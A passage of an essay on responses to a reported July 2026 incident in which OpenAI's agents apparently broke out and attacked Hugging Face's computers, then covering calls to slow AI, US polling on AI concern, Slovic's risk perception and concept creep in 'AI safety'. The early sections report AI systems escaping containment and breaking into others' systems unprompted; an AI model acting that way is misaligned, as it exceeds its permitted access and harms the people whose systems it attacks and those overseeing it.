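Altman did not sign the statement at first, though he told reporters that OpenAI had helped with its wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. He called the Hugging Face attack the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". This puzzled Scott Alexander. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he pointed out that Altman had read the literature on AI risk for years and that the attack was just what it had led people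 to expect. In experiments on near misses, people felt safer without lowering their estimate of the risk. Altman may have had the reverse reaction, feeling less safe without learning much that was new to him.

**What the statement could change.** Alexander argued, in reply to people who thought a vague open letter was worthless, that the statement put slowing down on the list of respectable policies and made it common knowledge inside the companies that executives approved of the idea. Yudkowsky had said that a fire alarm serves a very similar function. Shakeel Hashim, who edits the publication Transformer, also thought the statement's main purpose was to create common knowledge. If every American company was willing to stop as long as the others did, and they all knew this, the government could make a rule for everyone.

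Common knowledge that every company is worried is enough only if each would rather everyone slowed down than have the market to itself. A company with that preference keeps going only because it fears that the others won't slow down, and a public statement can remove that fear. Axios called the situation a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each company does best by continuing while the others stop. Companies in that position still have a reason to continue even if they all know that the others are worried, so they need an enforced rule. The signatories' appeal to a government suggests that they saw their situation this way, as does their statement that competitive pressure stopped any one company from slowing down alone.

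The American government was not obviously willing. The day after the statement appeared, President Trump was asked about the attack and about regulation. He said his administration was looking at controls, but he didn't want to restrict the companies and come second to China. Hashim considered China the harder problem, because a treaty would need a way for each country to check on the other, and the technology for doing so was still in development.

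Some people doubted that even this incident was genuine. Longer Ramblings' *We have been warned* rebuts the theory that OpenAI staged the attack for publicity. It argues that Hugging Face, and perhaps the police, would have had to take part, and that OpenAI would have been advertising its inability to contain its own models. The essay says that people who sincerely believe the theory are rare, but a reader replied that the prevailing view on Reddit and Bluesky was that the whole story must be fake. That is one person's impression, but Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of disagreement.

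Specialists also disagreed about what the attack meant. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought that OpenAI might not have given some of the models any alignment training, which teaches models to behave as people intend. In that case, the attack couldn't show that such training fails. He feared that people who worry about AI would claim too much and look foolish later. Alexander thought this warning was useful but noted that it rested on a guess about the models.

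*Pulling the Fire Alarm* (2026), an essay on a discussion forum, describes how a software engineer decided to act on AI safety more than three years after he first considered it. By July 2026, his employer had told him to stop writing code himself, Anthropic had withheld a model as too dangerous, an AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture, and OpenAI's agents had broken out. He resolved to quadruple his small donations and look into starting a local campaign group. He announced this publicly because he doubted that any single event would be a signal for everyone to act at once.

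His reasons accumulated, as Grace expected, and he agreed with Yudkowsky that no alarm would ring. For developers' employees, the July attack and the statement together came closer to an alarm than Yudkowsky had thought possible. A thousand people with inside knowledge said openly that the world might need to slow down, and their employers did not punish them. But they were asking for the tools to slow down later, and nobody had to stop work that week because of the statement.

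A court can impose a standard on developers who have never agreed on one. If a state sued over an attack like this one, the case might depend on what the developer should have foreseen. Earlier warnings, including any the developer had published, could then help the state. But a ruling could take years, and by then developers would be using very different models.

### Whether a mild first incident is reassuring

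The attack did little lasting damage, and the economist Tyler Cowen counted this as a reason to worry less. On this view, people had predicted for decades that AI systems would escape and cause harm, and when one did, the harm was limited to some computers, which the victim rebuilt.

Alexander replied with three comparisons. A doctor diagnoses early cancer, and the first symptom is a slight cough. People warn that Japan will attack Pearl Harbor, and the first bomb hits an empty part of a ship. A hurricane is forecast to reach a town, and the first cloud brings light rain. In each case people learn that the danger is real, but its mild start is little guide to what follows, because some dangers grow and others have many chances to cause harm. Alexander thought that before July one could just about believe that AI systems would never break into other people's computers unprompted. Once they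 had, people could estimate the harm from what they already knew about hacking and how quickly AI improves.

Some arithmetic with invented numbers supports him. Suppose that one theory holds that such break-ins are always harmless, and another that one in ten is disastrous. The first theory makes a harmless first incident certain, and the second makes it 90% likely. Someone who had thought the theories equally plausible should now give the "always harmless" theory a probability of

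$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.9} \approx 0.53$$

The incident has moved that person from 50% to 53%.

Cowen's view is stronger against people who had expected no survivable warning. The July attack is evidence against the theory that the first AI to escape would be too clever for people to survive. It is also evidence that developers may get several chances to learn. Alexander accepted part of this. He took some comfort from people's tendency to pay attention once a problem has begun, though he expected a true superintelligence to avoid giving them a warning.

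### What the public thinks

Surveys of the American public show a different pattern from the opinions of developers and governments. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or "equally concerned and excited". The percentages below come from this series and leave out the few who gave no answer.

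| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Nearly all the change came in about eight months after December 2022, when ChatGPT spread and the extinction warnings appeared. The survey can't show how much each contributed. Since then the figures have barely moved. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults, has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, so the rise from 50% to 52% could be chance. Neither the Paris summit nor Anthropic's announcement about Mythos Preview visibly changed public opinion. The June 2026 survey ended on the 28th, more than three weeks before OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face attack, so it can't show any effect of the attack.

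A flat trend can hide changes in opinion, because the question offers only three answers. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is frightened in 2026 would give the same answer both times. Pew did find that concern was still rising among young adults and that more people feared losing jobs to AI.

Other pollsters ask whether AI is advancing too quickly. In February 2026, 63% of American adults said it was, 19% thought the pace about right and 2% thought it too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Excluding the 16% who were not sure, the first figure would be 75%. A poll from 9 to 11 May found that 71% thought AI was advancing too fast. In another, from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats (71%), Republicans (66%) and independents (59%) thought so, and that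 only 1% of respondents thought AI was moving too slowly. These polls differ in their wording and answer options, so a gap of a few points between them doesn't show a trend. Together, though, they indicate that most Americans, in both parties, would like AI to develop more slowly.

This opinion has not produced a rule either. Most people don't choose when a company releases a model, and "too quickly" doesn't specify a precaution. Their worries also mostly differ from those of the people who wrote about containment. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten respondents thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that majorities in its February survey expected AI to put their personal information at risk. A law that protected jobs and privacy might satisfy many of these people without affecting how OpenAI tests its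 agents.

### Why worried people keep using AI

Americans are using AI more, even as they worry about it. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who said they use AI daily for personal activities rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, while the share who said they never do fell from 51% to 38%. Over the same months, daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%, and the share who never used it at work fell from 58% to 45%.

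If 62% of adults use AI at least occasionally and 52% are more concerned than excited about it, at least 14% must be in both groups, because the two figures add up to 114%. This minimum is rough because the surveys took place at different times, and the true overlap is probably much larger.

*Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, helps explain such people. He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable and voluntary they were. The ratings fell into two broad groups. One, which he called dread, combined lack of control, possible catastrophe and involuntary exposure. The other covered risks that seem new, hard to observe or poorly understood. The more dread a hazard inspired, the more strongly people wanted the government to reduce it.

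People's judgments of risk often did not match the number of deaths. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The League's members ranked X-rays 22nd, while experts ranked them seventh. People choose to have X-rays, know what they are for, and benefit from them personally.

Using a chatbot is like getting an X-ray in that the user chooses to do it, can stop at any time, and benefits directly. The race to build more powerful AI systems is closer to nuclear power, since almost nobody chose to take part and the possible harm is enormous and unfamiliar. Someone can therefore enjoy using a chatbot and dread the race without contradiction. Rising chatbot use doesn't show that people have accepted the risks of advanced AI, and people who worry about those risks won't necessarily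 give up chatbots.

This explanation is limited because Slovic did not study AI and some use is hardly voluntary, as with the engineer whose employer told him to stop writing code. Familiarity may also change what people believe about the larger danger. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for three years without harm may treat that experience as evidence about AI in general, though it is evidence only about chatbots. If many people made that mistake, concern should have fallen as use grew, but in Pew's series it hasn't.

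Slovic also observed that a small accident can have enormous consequences if it seems to be a sign of worse to come, particularly in a technology that people don't understand. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, but it cost the nuclear industry far more than many fatal accidents have cost other industries. By his reasoning, the Hugging Face attack's effect on opinion would depend on what people thought it meant for the future, so those who dismissed it because it did so little harm were judging it by the wrong measure.

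Experts have often used findings like Slovic's to argue that the public is frightened only because it is ignorant. That is harder to argue about AI, because many of the people asking for a way to slow down build AI for a living. But they are a self-selected minority of the industry, and other specialists are optimistic.

### What "safe" has come to cover

People can also agree that AI should be safe while meaning different things. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the meaning of "safe" has widened. They borrow *concept creep* from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual expansion of ideas connected with harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a more powerful child. The term later expanded to milder acts, which Haslam calls vertical creep, and to new kinds of behaviour, such as harassment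 online or between adults at work, which he calls horizontal creep.

Fearnley and Habli start from the engineering definition of safety used for railways and power stations, under which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They find that the term "AI safety" has widened to cover social injustice, such as biased hiring software, and the possible extinction of humanity. It also covers milder harm to health, such as loneliness or dependence on a chatbot. The British government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit covered bias and disruption to the labour market as well as loss of control.

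Fearnley and Habli see advantages in the broader meaning of "safety". Developers who consider more kinds of harm may notice how one leads to another. They also have to specify which harms they mean when they argue that a system is safe, which makes the argument easier to check. But a word that covers everything is little use for setting priorities. John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, complained that the Bletchley declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the expansion to making the agency that protects workers from injury responsible for discrimination and layoffs too. It has also divided researchers, some of whom don't want their work associated with fears of extinction. Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is progress overall.

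Their conclusion depends on where the history starts. Extinction is a late addition if it starts with railway engineering, but not if it starts with the early literature on AI. Turing spoke in 1951 of machines taking control, long before anyone worried about biased hiring software. They also rely on selected documents and don't count how people have used the word over time. And the meaning can narrow again. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, the government said that it would concentrate on crime and national security and leave bias aside.

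The main difficulty with risk norms is that a broad word such as "concerned" can make agreement look wider than it is. A parent worried about a chatbot's effect on a teenager, a clerk who expects to lose her job and an engineer who has read the Hugging Face reports may all tell a pollster that they are more concerned than excited, but they would not ask a developer for the same precautions.

The list of harms has grown, but developers have become willing to release much more capable models. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 partly because it could write a plausible news article. Every leading chatbot can now do that far better. This worry is still on the list of harms, but no developer treats it as a reason to delay a release.
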